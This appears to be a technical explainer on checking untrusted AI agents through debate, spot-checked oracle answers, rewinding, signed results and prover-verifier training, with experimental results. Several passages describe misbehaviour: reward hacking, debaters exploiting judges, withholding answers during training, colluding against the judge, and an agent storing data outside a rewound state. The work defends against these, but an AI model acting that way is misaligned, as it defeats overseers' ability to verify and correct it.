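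Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most of the studies find this. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of that is at most 4%, so $\rho$ is 4. It would still be 4 with 6,000 studies in the same proportion. But if a conclusion needs all 60 of its subclaims to be true, a 1% chance of error in each could give the conclusion up to a 60% chance of error, so $\rho$ is 60. Many scientific conclusions resemble the first case, while mathematical proofs resemble the second, as does the claim that none of the company's pages shows a breach.

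To make late evidence count for more, the payments grow by a factor of $\rho$ from each round to the next. If there are $d$ rounds of division, the theorem gives two guarantees:

- *Completeness*: if an honest prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and its argument is $\rho$-stable, its expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. This holds except on a small share of questions where these conditions may fail.
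- *Soundness*: for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to $p/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, where $p$ is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and $\eta$ is a small margin.

A prover that is right 90% of the time can earn at most about 90% of what an honest one earns. An unstable argument may lead the protocol to reject a true claim, but it doesn't help a dishonest prover, because soundness doesn't require stability.

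These guarantees concern average payoffs, so the judge can still reach the wrong verdict in any one debate. Developers can use the protocol to train a model that is usually right, but a single debate doesn't prove to a customer that an answer is correct.

The estimator needs more computing than the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound its size by order $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$ operations, where $n$ is the length of the question and any operation may run the prover's model. The factor $q\,2^{3q}$ is 1,536 for three subclaims and over ten billion for ten. In a small argument with ten rounds, each decided by majority among three subclaims that are all true, $\rho$ is 1.5. If $\eta$ is 1% of the honest payoff, the bound for this argument exceeds ten trillion times $n$, ignoring constants. The full argument has only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ smallest parts, so the bound is useful only for much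 larger arguments.

Debate saves human work because each debate needs human judgement only in its last round. In the same example, training would get a useful signal after about 58 ($1.5^{10}$) debates, compared with about 59,049 if an opponent had to find a single hidden flaw by picking subclaims at random.

The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that the proof constructs the estimator with an exponential-time algorithm, so ordinary training would have to find it another way.

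### What experiments have found

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels, competition between the agents raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the debaters could quote but the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without a debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested weak models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judges could see the same material as the debaters, debate didn't consistently make them more accurate than they were alone.

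In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how often a weaker model successfully oversees a stronger one when the two are 400 Elo points apart. In chess, a player with that advantage would score about ten points for every one their opponent scored. The weaker model succeeded in about 52% of debates and in less than 14% of attempts in three other oversight games. Success rates fell as the stronger model improved.

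*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with people, with 507 participants across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant chose between two statements before and after reading one debate, and the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

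The judges improved, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But their significance test gives $p = 1.0$ for that rise, so it is no evidence of an effect. Groups did better than individuals, and weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Models gained less from debate than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

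In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why debate helps some model judges and not others. A model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of it, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much better the judges did with a critic than when they heard only the proposer. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

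| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. As Elasky and colleagues say, five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on debate, a developer can measure whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and whether the judge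 checks the critic's objections.

In the training runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Elasky and colleagues, 2026), one model proposed a solution, another criticised it, the first replied, and a judge gave a verdict. Outside training, most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues did not examine whether rebuttals help in training. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper gave the first evidence that training with debate reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. They also cite another 2026 experiment in which debaters became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

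Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis showing that systematic errors by human judges could also let dishonest debaters win, although juries with varied members may reduce the risk. The theorems model the human as an oracle, so they give no protection against a mistake that most people make.

### Does debate need an honest debater?

Critics object that debate assumes too much about the debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* lists three requirements: both models must have an incentive to compete, they must be equally able, and one of them must be truthful. Two agents from the same developer might miss the same errors. They might also do better by cooperating against the judge.

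Supporters reply that training is meant to make the models honest, so the method doesn't assume that they already are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyze prover-estimator debate when the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then learns the best response to it. They prove that a prover that knows the answers and has stable arguments will answer almost all questions correctly once neither side can gain noticeably by changing its strategy. Some protocols also don't require the two sides to be equally able. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest side that can carry out the task itself and predict the human's answers can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Developers can also make the debaters equally able by using two copies of one model, as Carro and colleagues did in their experiment.

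The reply is strong for a developer that controls the training, but it depends on the training reaching such a balance. AISI warns that a debater might deliberately withhold its best answers during training so that they are never reinforced. Elasky and colleagues' results also suggest that, in practice, a critic has to be better than the judge.

The reply is weaker for agents with different owners, because nobody has trained them against each other. Suppose the routing company's answers are wrong 20% of the time, and a rival agent finds a shorter route in 60% of these cases. If the rival finds nothing, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 20% to about 9%. If the rival could find 99% of errors, the chance would fall to about 0.25%. The scheduling agent sees only that the rival found nothing, so it needs independent evidence of how good the rival is and whether it was trying.

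## Can one untrusted agent be checked without an honest opponent?

Debate needs an opponent that can find the first agent's errors and wants to expose them, and a customer who hires a single agent may not have one. Barbara and colleagues' theorem rules out a general shortcut for a single prover, because a result may depend on one answer from an oracle, such as a lawyer. Three papers from 2026 avoid this limit by adding assumptions. *How to Avoid Debate*, from the International Conference on Machine Learning, mainly covers tasks where a few wrong answers cannot change the result. Guan and colleagues study the same tasks but also let the verifier return the prover to an earlier state, which makes the proof take less work. Chiesa and colleagues have the oracle sign its answers, so that a prover can use them without revealing the questions.

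### Spot-checking the oracle's answers

Suppose an agent reviews 10,000 customer complaints and reports that the company handled most of them fairly. A lawyer needs three minutes to judge one complaint, so judging them all would take 500 hours. If the lawyer would find that only 4,500 were handled fairly, the agent must list false answers for at least 501 complaints, just over 5% of the total, to support its report. The verifier gives the lawyer 90 random complaints, which take four and a half hours to judge, and compares the lawyer's answers with the agent's list. The probability that this check misses every false answer is at most $0.95^{90}$, which is just under 1%.

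A computation is *$\varepsilon$-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. This review is 5%-robust because changing 500 answers would raise the count only to 5,000, which is not a majority. The number of checks depends on $\varepsilon$, not on the number of answers, so 90 would also be enough for a million complaints. But if $\varepsilon$ is only 0.1%, the same confidence takes about 4,600 checks.

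The lawyer could also estimate the share of fair complaints without any agent by judging a random sample. The lawyer would need to judge about 540 complaints to have only a 1% chance of mistaking 45% for a majority. In general, sampling alone takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ judgements, while checking an agent's list takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$.

The agent has to commit to its list before it learns which entries the verifier will check. The simplest protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* uses a hash tree for this.

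1. The prover runs the whole program, writes down every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over the list.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows a list matching the root and that the program, given these answers, asks exactly these questions and produces the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks random entries. The prover opens them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

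Step 2 needs no oracle, because a program that reads its answers from a list is an ordinary computation. Step 2 also stops the prover from replacing a complaint that is hard to answer with an easy one. If the result is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the listed answers are false, and step 3 will probably find one of them.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

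Because this protocol relies on a hash tree, it is an argument, which means it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* also gives protocols that are sound against every prover. They build on *interactive proofs of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long input and must reject an input only if it is far from every valid one. Here the input is the list of questions and answers.

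The verifier can read the list only by asking the prover for entries. It can check an answer by asking the oracle, but it must also know that the program would have asked that question. If the program chooses all its questions before receiving any answers, it can compute them without the oracle, and the Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol can prove that they are correct.

In many reviews, however, later questions depend on earlier answers. The lawyer might first classify each complaint, and the program would then choose its next questions accordingly, so working out the second round of questions involves the oracle. The verifier could ask for another proof of proximity, showing that these questions follow from the first-round answers. But this would show only that they follow from some list close to the true one. With 10,000 answers and 500 permitted changes, an enormous number of lists qualify,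 and they may lead to different second-round questions. A cheating prover could wait to see which second-round entries the verifier requests and then choose the first-round list that suits it best.

The prover can solve this problem by sending a checksum of each round's list before any checking begins. If at most one entry may change, two numbers are enough: the sum of the entries, and the sum of each entry multiplied by its position. For the list 0, 1, 1, 0, these are 2 and 5. Changing the first entry to 1 gives 3 and 6, and changing the last instead gives 3 and 9. No two lists that each differ from the original in at most one place have the same checksum. Each later proof must show that its list is close to the right one and matches the checksum, which leaves at most one possible list.

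Unlike a hash, this kind of checksum can't be defeated by more computing power. But it is longer, because its length grows with the number of permitted changes. Permitting 500 changes requires a checksum of 1,000 numbers.

The table gives the bounds, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the length of each question. The program takes an input of length $n$, has a circuit of depth $D$, and asks $\ell$ questions in $d$ rounds.

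| Setting | Sound against | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Messages back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one round of questions | every prover | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n$ | $D$ |
| Robust, $d$ rounds of questions | every prover | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d(\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ | $dD$ |
| Robust, with a hash tree | provers with limited computing power | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon + n$ | constant |
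| Low-degree oracle | provers with limited computing power | 1 | $n$ | $\log n$ |

The term $\varepsilon\ell D$ can be large. With a million questions and $\varepsilon$ at 5%, it is 50,000 times the depth of the circuit. A 5%-robust program is also 0.1%-robust, so the verifier can use 0.1% instead and reduce this term fifty-fold, but it must then ask the oracle about fifty times as many questions. This is worth doing if the oracle is a fast database, but not if it is a human expert such as a lawyer.

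### When is a task robust?

*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much. This is convincing for averages and overall ratings, but less so for safety checks, which often look for a single serious failure. For example, one page is enough to disprove the claim that none of the company's pages shows a breach.

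The paper suggests making tasks robust by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against scattered human errors but not with the claim about breaches. If five lawyers answer each of the 20,000 questions, a cheating prover needs three false answers out of 100,000, a smaller share than one in 20,000. Robustness has to hold for the worst choice of changed answers, because a cheating prover will put its false answers where they matter.

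Asking more people also fails when they share a mistake. If three lawyers each misjudge a random 10% of complaints, their majority is wrong on 2.8%. If all three misread the same regulation, they misjudge the same complaints, and voting doesn't correct the errors. The check would then pass an agent that copies the lawyers' mistake and could fail one that applies the regulation correctly.

The verifier also needs to know $\varepsilon$, which it usually can't know in advance. If the lawyer would call 4,990 of the complaints fair, eleven false answers are enough to create a majority, and 90 checks miss all of them about 90% of the time. One solution is to require a margin. If the agent must list more than 5,500 fair complaints, a majority remains even if 500 of those answers are false. But an honest agent then can't prove a true majority of 52%.

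In theory the honest prover asks the oracle every question. Asking a human every question would defeat the purpose, so a real agent would have to predict the lawyer's answers. An agent that gets 1% of them wrong would fail a test of 90 checks about 60% of the time, even if its report is right. The verifier could allow some mismatches instead. With 500 checks and up to 13 mismatches allowed, it would almost always accept this agent, and it would accept one with 5% false answers less than 1% of the time. Those 500 checks would take the lawyer 25 hours.

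Nobody has yet established which realistic tasks are robust enough. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves this question to future experiments.

### Oracles that follow a polynomial

The paper's other result does not need robustness, but it requires an oracle whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial and that the verifier can query at any point of a finite field. Suppose a database has the entries 3 and 5, encoded as $O(x) = 3 + 2x$, and a program reads entry 1 and then entry 0. The arithmetic is again in the field of 101 elements.

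1. The prover finds a polynomial $G$ that lists the questions in order. Here $G(z) = 2 - z$, because $G(1) = 1$ and $G(2) = 0$.
2. It puts $G$ into $O$ to get a polynomial that lists the answers, $F(z) = O(G(z)) = 7 - 2z$. This gives $F(1) = 5$ and $F(2) = 3$.
3. It commits to both polynomials and proves that the program reaches the claimed result with these questions and answers.
4. The verifier picks a random point $u$, and the prover opens $G(u)$ and $F(u)$. The verifier makes one query to check that $F(u) = O(G(u))$.

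Suppose the prover claims that the second answer was 4. It might commit to $6 - z$ in place of $F$, since $6 - z$ gives 5 at $z = 1$ and 4 at $z = 2$. If the verifier picks 10, then $G(10)$ is $-8$, which is 93 modulo 101, and the database returns $O(93) = 88$. The false polynomial gives 97, so the verifier rejects. The two polynomials agree only at $z = 1$.

If the program asks $S$ questions and the oracle has degree $d$, a list with even one false answer passes with probability at most $Sd/|\mathbb{F}|$. For a million questions, degree 20 and a field of $2^{128}$ elements, this bound is about $6 \times 10^{-32}$. The method would therefore work even for claims that a single answer can overturn.

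But the method suits an encoded database rather than a human expert such as a lawyer. Its commitments rely on a lattice problem, so the 2026 results on structured lattices may be relevant. The paper presents the protocol as a step towards handling any oracle that a simple machine-learning model can learn, which would cover more cases but is still an open problem.

### Returning the prover to a saved state

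When a developer checks its own model, the prover is a program on the verifier's machine. The verifier can save the program's complete state, ask a question, then restore that state and ask a different one. Guan and colleagues call a protocol that uses this power a *rewindable interactive proof*.

A verifier can use rewinding instead of commitments to stop the prover from fitting later answers to earlier questions. To read entries 17 and 4,001 of a long written proof, the verifier saves the prover's state, asks for entry 17, restores the state and asks for entry 4,001. Restoring the state erases the first question, so the second answer can depend only on the saved state and the number 4,001. The saved state therefore determines the prover's answer about every entry, as if the prover had written down the whole proof beforehand. A hash tree also fixes the answers in advance, but only against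 provers that can't break the hash function.

Earlier protocols used a separate prover to confirm that the main one was answering from a fixed proof, much as police question two suspects in separate rooms. This reduced the chance of catching a cheat in proportion to the number of entries the verifier read. Rewinding a single prover to an earlier state avoids that reduction.

Guan and colleagues use rewinding for robust computations. The prover computes an encoded record of the computation, including the oracle's claimed answers. The verifier reads a few parts of this record to check that it leads to the claimed output, then compares about $1.8/\varepsilon$ randomly chosen claimed answers with the oracle's actual answers. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, one run takes 36 oracle queries and accepts a false result with probability at most one third. Five runs reduce this probability to less than half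 a percent.

The verifier must read the program once in advance. After that, its time grows only with $1/\varepsilon$ and the lengths of the input and output, apart from logarithmic factors. It no longer includes the large term $\varepsilon\ell D$, even though the protocol is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. The honest prover's time is proportional to the length of the original computation.

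### Two experiments with rewinding

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a handwritten-digit classifier similar to the judge in the first debate experiment. The oracle takes six pixels and a digit and answers yes if the classifier predicts that digit from those pixels. The program queries the oracle on many random sets of six pixels from one image and accepts the digit if more than half of the answers are yes.

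The researchers used 50 images and set the error at $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. The table gives median results.

| Answers the program uses | Verifier's oracle queries | Time to run the program directly | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 65,536 | 76 | 0.015 ms | 0.7 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.1 ms | 58 ms |
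| 67 million ($2^{26}$) | 80 | 15.5 ms | 1.9 ms | 910 ms |

The verifier becomes faster than direct evaluation at about seven million answers. This understates the benefit, because the researchers had computed all the classifier's answers in advance and the program only had to look them up. If each answer took a second to compute, 67 million would take more than two years, while 80 would take 80 seconds.

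The number of queries stays nearly constant because the median $\varepsilon$ was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. Each check therefore misses a false answer with a probability of about 0.69, and about 77 checks are enough. The task is unusually robust, and the researchers had selected images on which the program was robust. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated such a clear majority without a prover, from a sample of about the same size. The experiment shows that the protocol runs at this scale, but a prover is more useful when the program does more than count answers.

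Their other experiment measured how much time rewinding saves the prover. They replaced the hash trees in Flock, a recent SNARK for hash computations, with rewinding. The new prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, and in the largest case its time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. Part of the gain comes from using a lower security level, which is enough when the verifier sees every attempt. The prover also saves time by finishing only the parts of the encoding that the verifier asks to read.

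Neither experiment includes the overhead of restoring a real model. The protocol restores the prover before every query, and for a large language model this could mean copying a lot of data each time.

### Agents with memory outside the saved state

The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, an agent with tools could write the verifier's question to a file on another server. When the verifier restarts the agent from the saved state, the agent won't remember the question, but it can read the file. It could also send an email or leave a message for another agent. Even a web search may leave a trace in a site's logs that the agent can read later.

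The verifier can reduce this risk by letting the agent collect the oracle's answers, then cutting off its outside access before asking the first question. An honest prover needs nothing from outside after that point. But the verifier must be sure that every outside channel is closed. This is easier when testing a model in a sealed environment than when checking an agent in the middle of a job.

Rewinding also requires control of the prover's machine. A developer can rewind a model it is training, but the scheduling agent can't rewind an agent on the routing company's servers. Guan and colleagues suggest running the prover on trusted hardware or in a virtual machine that can save its state. The customer would then have to trust the hardware or whoever runs the virtual machine.

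### Checking a secret against an oracle

A spot check shows the checker whatever is checked. Chiesa and colleagues describe a company whose AI has designed a drug. A possible partner wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties, and only laboratory tests can provide it. The partner would need a sample to run the tests itself, but it could use that sample to work out the molecule's structure, which is the company's trade secret.

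The partner might accept a slow check if it keeps the molecule secret. Chiesa and colleagues ask whether zero knowledge is possible when the verifier can take much longer than the tests themselves, and they prove that no method works for every oracle.

The proof reuses the cheat from the earlier impossibility theorem, in which a company runs the honest prover's program on invented test results. Suppose no molecule passes every test, but the company picks one at random and pretends it passed them all. It sends exactly the messages an honest company would send if this molecule had passed. The partner can tell the two cases apart only by asking the laboratory about this molecule.

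In a protocol that usually rejects the cheat, the partner must therefore usually ask that question, even when the company is honest. To ask it, the partner must know the structure. There are far too many candidates for the partner to have found the structure without help, so it must have learned the structure from the proof.

The theorem rules out even a weaker kind of privacy, in which the partner may learn something about the molecule but not enough to identify it or any other molecule that passes. But it assumes random test results, whereas similar molecules often behave alike, so special methods may still exist for particular tests.

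A second agent helps a lot with speed but does not solve the problem. If both debaters know the molecule, the dishonest one can reveal it to the partner. If only the company's agent knows it, the opponent and the partner can act together as a single verifier, so the same proof applies. This holds for debates in which the honest opponent needs only a practical amount of computing.

### Signed answers

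The obstacle disappears if the laboratory signs its results, because the partner can then check a result without repeating the test.

1. The company submits the molecule to the laboratory. The laboratory returns each result with a digital signature that covers both the question and the answer.
2. The company keeps the structure and the signed results secret.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it has a molecule and a set of results, that every signature is valid under the laboratory's public key, and that the results meet the agreed standard.

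Step 3 is an ordinary computation because checking a signature needs no oracle. The partner needs only the public key and never contacts the laboratory about the molecule. The partner's work grows slowly with the number of tests, and the method's only cryptographic assumption is that collision-resistant hash functions exist.

Chiesa and colleagues also apply this to medical records. An employer could learn that a worker is fit to work at heights, based on a physician's signed judgements, without seeing the records.

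Signatures work whether or not the task is robust, because a cheating prover would have to forge a signature for even one false answer. They could therefore support the claim that none of the company's pages shows a breach. But the lawyer would still have to work for 1,000 hours, because the agent needs a signature for each of the 20,000 answers and can't substitute its own predictions. Afterwards, though, any number of customers can check the result without asking the lawyer again. If the oracle is a database or another AI model, signing many answers takes little effort, and trusted hardware can do it.

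As the signer, the laboratory sees every question and so learns the structure. The company must trust it to keep the structure private, and the partner must trust it to sign only genuine results and protect its key. Such trust is fairly realistic for an established testing laboratory with a reputation to lose. The laboratory would also have to confirm that the sample is the molecule named in the signed statement.

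Repeated tests are another weakness. In the theory, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but real tests vary. If a bad molecule passes by chance 5% of the time, a company that repeats the test ten times has a 40% chance of at least one pass. It could then use that result and hide the others. To prevent this, the laboratory could sign the number of attempts along with the result.

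### What each route trusts

All of these methods need an exact description of the program, including which questions it asks and how it combines the answers. *How to Avoid Debate* lists tasks without such a description as an open problem. The methods also assume the oracle's answers are correct. The table shows what else the verifier has to trust, with debate for comparison.

| Route | What the verifier trusts | What would break it |
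|---|---|---|
| Debate | an opponent that is honest and able to find errors | a weak opponent, or one that cooperates with the first agent |
| Spot checks with a hash tree | the task's robustness and a hash function | a result that depends on a few answers, or a broken hash function |
| Spot checks with checksums | the task's robustness | a result that depends on a few answers |
| Low-degree oracle | whoever encoded the oracle, and the cryptography behind the commitments | a wrong encoding, or an attack on the commitments |
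| Rewinding | the task's robustness and full control of the prover's state | a result that depends on a few answers, or memory outside the saved state |
| Signed answers | the signer, the signature scheme and a hash function | false or selectively reported results, a stolen key, or broken cryptography |

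## Can models learn to prove and to verify?

In the protocols described so far, a person designs the verifier, which requires an exact description of the task, and often there isn't one. For example, no program can decide in general whether a piece of code does what a customer asked for in plain English. A developer could instead train two models together, one to prove and one to verify, and let them develop their own method of proof. This requires only examples with known answers. The developer could also write the verifier by hand and train only the prover, which works for fewer tasks but keeps the guarantees of a classical proof.

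### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks against each other in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. In one task, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover looks at the image and sends a message. The verifier, a weaker network, sees the image and the message and gives a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier is trained to be right, while the prover is trained to make the verifier answer yes, even when the answer is no.

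Training adjusts each network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it is doing. For an image $x$, a message $z$ and the right answer $y$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), the losses are

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_V(y \mid x, z)\right], \qquad L_P = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_V(1 \mid x, z)\right],$$

where $p_V$ is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all images. When the right answer is yes, both players want the same thing and the prover helps the verifier. When it is no, the prover gains by misleading the verifier. A verifier that does well in this game therefore has to be able to use honest help and resist deception, much as completeness and soundness require.

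The prover learned to send the position of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to look there. When the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the position of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and searched directly for messages that would fool it. The verifier still worked, but verifiers trained with provers that always cooperated were easy to deceive.

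### Why the order of play matters

An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that neither player has a reason to change. Whether an equilibrium is also a complete and sound proof system depends on who commits to a strategy first and when the players learn the input. Anil and colleagues examined all eight possible orders.

| Order of play | Is every equilibrium a valid proof system? | What can go wrong |
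|---|---|---|
| Verifier before prover, with the input revealed after the verifier's choice (2 orders) | yes | nothing |
| Both at once, then the input | no | the verifier ignores the prover, which then has no reason to be useful |
| Prover, then verifier, then the input | no | the prover hides what it knows |
| Any order in which the verifier learns the input before choosing its strategy (4 orders) | no | the verifier picks a rule that gives the right answer for this input only |

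A prover that commits first hides what it knows because informative messages would increase its loss. Suppose that half the images contain a plus sign and the verifier can't find it without help. If the prover's messages let the verifier become 90% sure of the right answer, the prover's average loss is $\frac12(-\ln 0.9) + \frac12(-\ln 0.1)$, or about 1.20. If the messages contain no information, the verifier always answers 50%, and the prover's loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69.

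If the verifier commits first, it can choose to accept only when it finds a plus sign at the stated position. The prover's best response is then to send the right position when there is one. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first and learns the input only afterwards, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. Their proof assumes that an error-free verifier is available.

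In practice, developers imitate this order by letting the prover adapt to the current verifier before changing the verifier again. Large neural networks trained this way may still fail to reach an equilibrium.

### Neural interactive proofs

The prover in this game sends one message, and the verifier can't ask questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) develops a framework that covers this game, debate and several new protocols. A protocol's designer specifies who can send messages to whom, in what order, and what loss each player minimizes.

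Hammond and Adam-Day also found a weakness in the earlier theory. When a proof system allows a small chance of error, as interactive proofs normally do, the equilibria of the one-message game need not match the valid proof systems. An unsound verifier can have a lower average loss than a sound one. Suppose verifier A is wrong 1% of the time on every input, while verifier B is always wrong on one input in a thousand and always right on the rest. B has a tenth of A's average error, but a cheating prover can fool B every time on the inputs it gets wrong, so B isn't sound.

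Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use worst-case losses in their basic protocol, which they call nip. Let $e_1$ be the verifier's highest probability of error on any true claim, and $e_0$ its highest probability of error on any false one. The losses are

$$L_V = e_1 + e_0, \qquad L_P = e_1 - e_0.$$

The prover lowers its loss by helping with true claims and cheating on false ones. If a problem has a valid proof system, the players' strategies form one if and only if they are an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier moving first.

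The table compares the main protocols. The complexity classes show what ideal players could prove, assuming an efficient verifier and provers with unlimited computing power. Trained networks may fall far short of this.

| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Class of claims | Zero-knowledge version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | one | one, from the prover | NP | no |
| Debate | two, competing | several | PSPACE | no |
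| nip | one | several, both ways | PSPACE | yes |
| mnip | two, with the same goal | several, both ways | NEXP | yes |

In mnip, the provers can't communicate with each other during the conversation, so the verifier can cross-examine them. The zero-knowledge versions add a second verifier, which tries to extract extra information from the prover, and a simulator, which tries to produce the same conversations without the prover. The prover's loss rises when the simulator fails, so the prover learns to reveal less.

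Hammond and Adam-Day first tested the protocols on graph isomorphism, using 10,000 graphs of about ten vertices each. They limited the verifier's network so that it couldn't distinguish all the graphs alone. With nip, verifiers learned to recognise isomorphic graphs almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. The task suits nip because the verifier can use a simple strategy of picking a random vertex in one graph and asking the prover for the matching vertex in the other. The verifier can't ask anything in the one-message game, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

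Hammond and Adam-Day's other test was closer to an agent's work. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program met a specification written in English. For each programming problem, they took two correct solutions and had a model insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini served as the verifier. The researchers trained both models over eight rounds on conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

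Accuracy was about 11% higher with nip and mnip than with a verifier trained alone. The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer such cases than the verifier working alone, and mnip had the fewest.

Part of this advantage probably came from a problem with the training. Without a prover, the verifier accepted few programs at the start, and training only on its correct verdicts made it accept even fewer. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose a lot. The protocols' average accuracy changed little, with some improving and others getting worse, but all of them had fewer cases in which the verifier always failed.

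### Training for legibility

A verifier model can also stand in for a person during training. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They call this ease of checking *legibility*.

A model from the GPT-4 family was first rewarded only for correct answers to primary-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

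The researchers then trained a prover and a much smaller verifier in rounds.

1. They train the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions by the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover against this verifier. The prompt tells the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, and a sneaky one for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.
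3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Its mistakes also became subtler, such as one wrong step in turning a word problem into an equation. The helpful prover became much more accurate than the original model, and by the end the contractors could judge its solutions as well as they had judged the original model's.

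A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing resources could still be fooled in the fourth round. One with a hundredth resisted every attack the researchers tried after the initial round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result.

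The assigned roles may matter too. When the researchers removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the verifier became somewhat more robust, but people did not get better at judging the solutions.

The training also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. Over successive rounds, the contractors caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues propose using such a model to train critics. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful models to be as persuasive as possible could help people manipulate others.

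### The accuracy lost to legibility

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

Kim and Lee tried a remedy that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested, in which one model solves the problem and another explains the solution. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's reasoning in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. If that answer is wrong, the verifier should reject the explanation. As in the original game, a sneaky translator tries to make wrong answers convincing.

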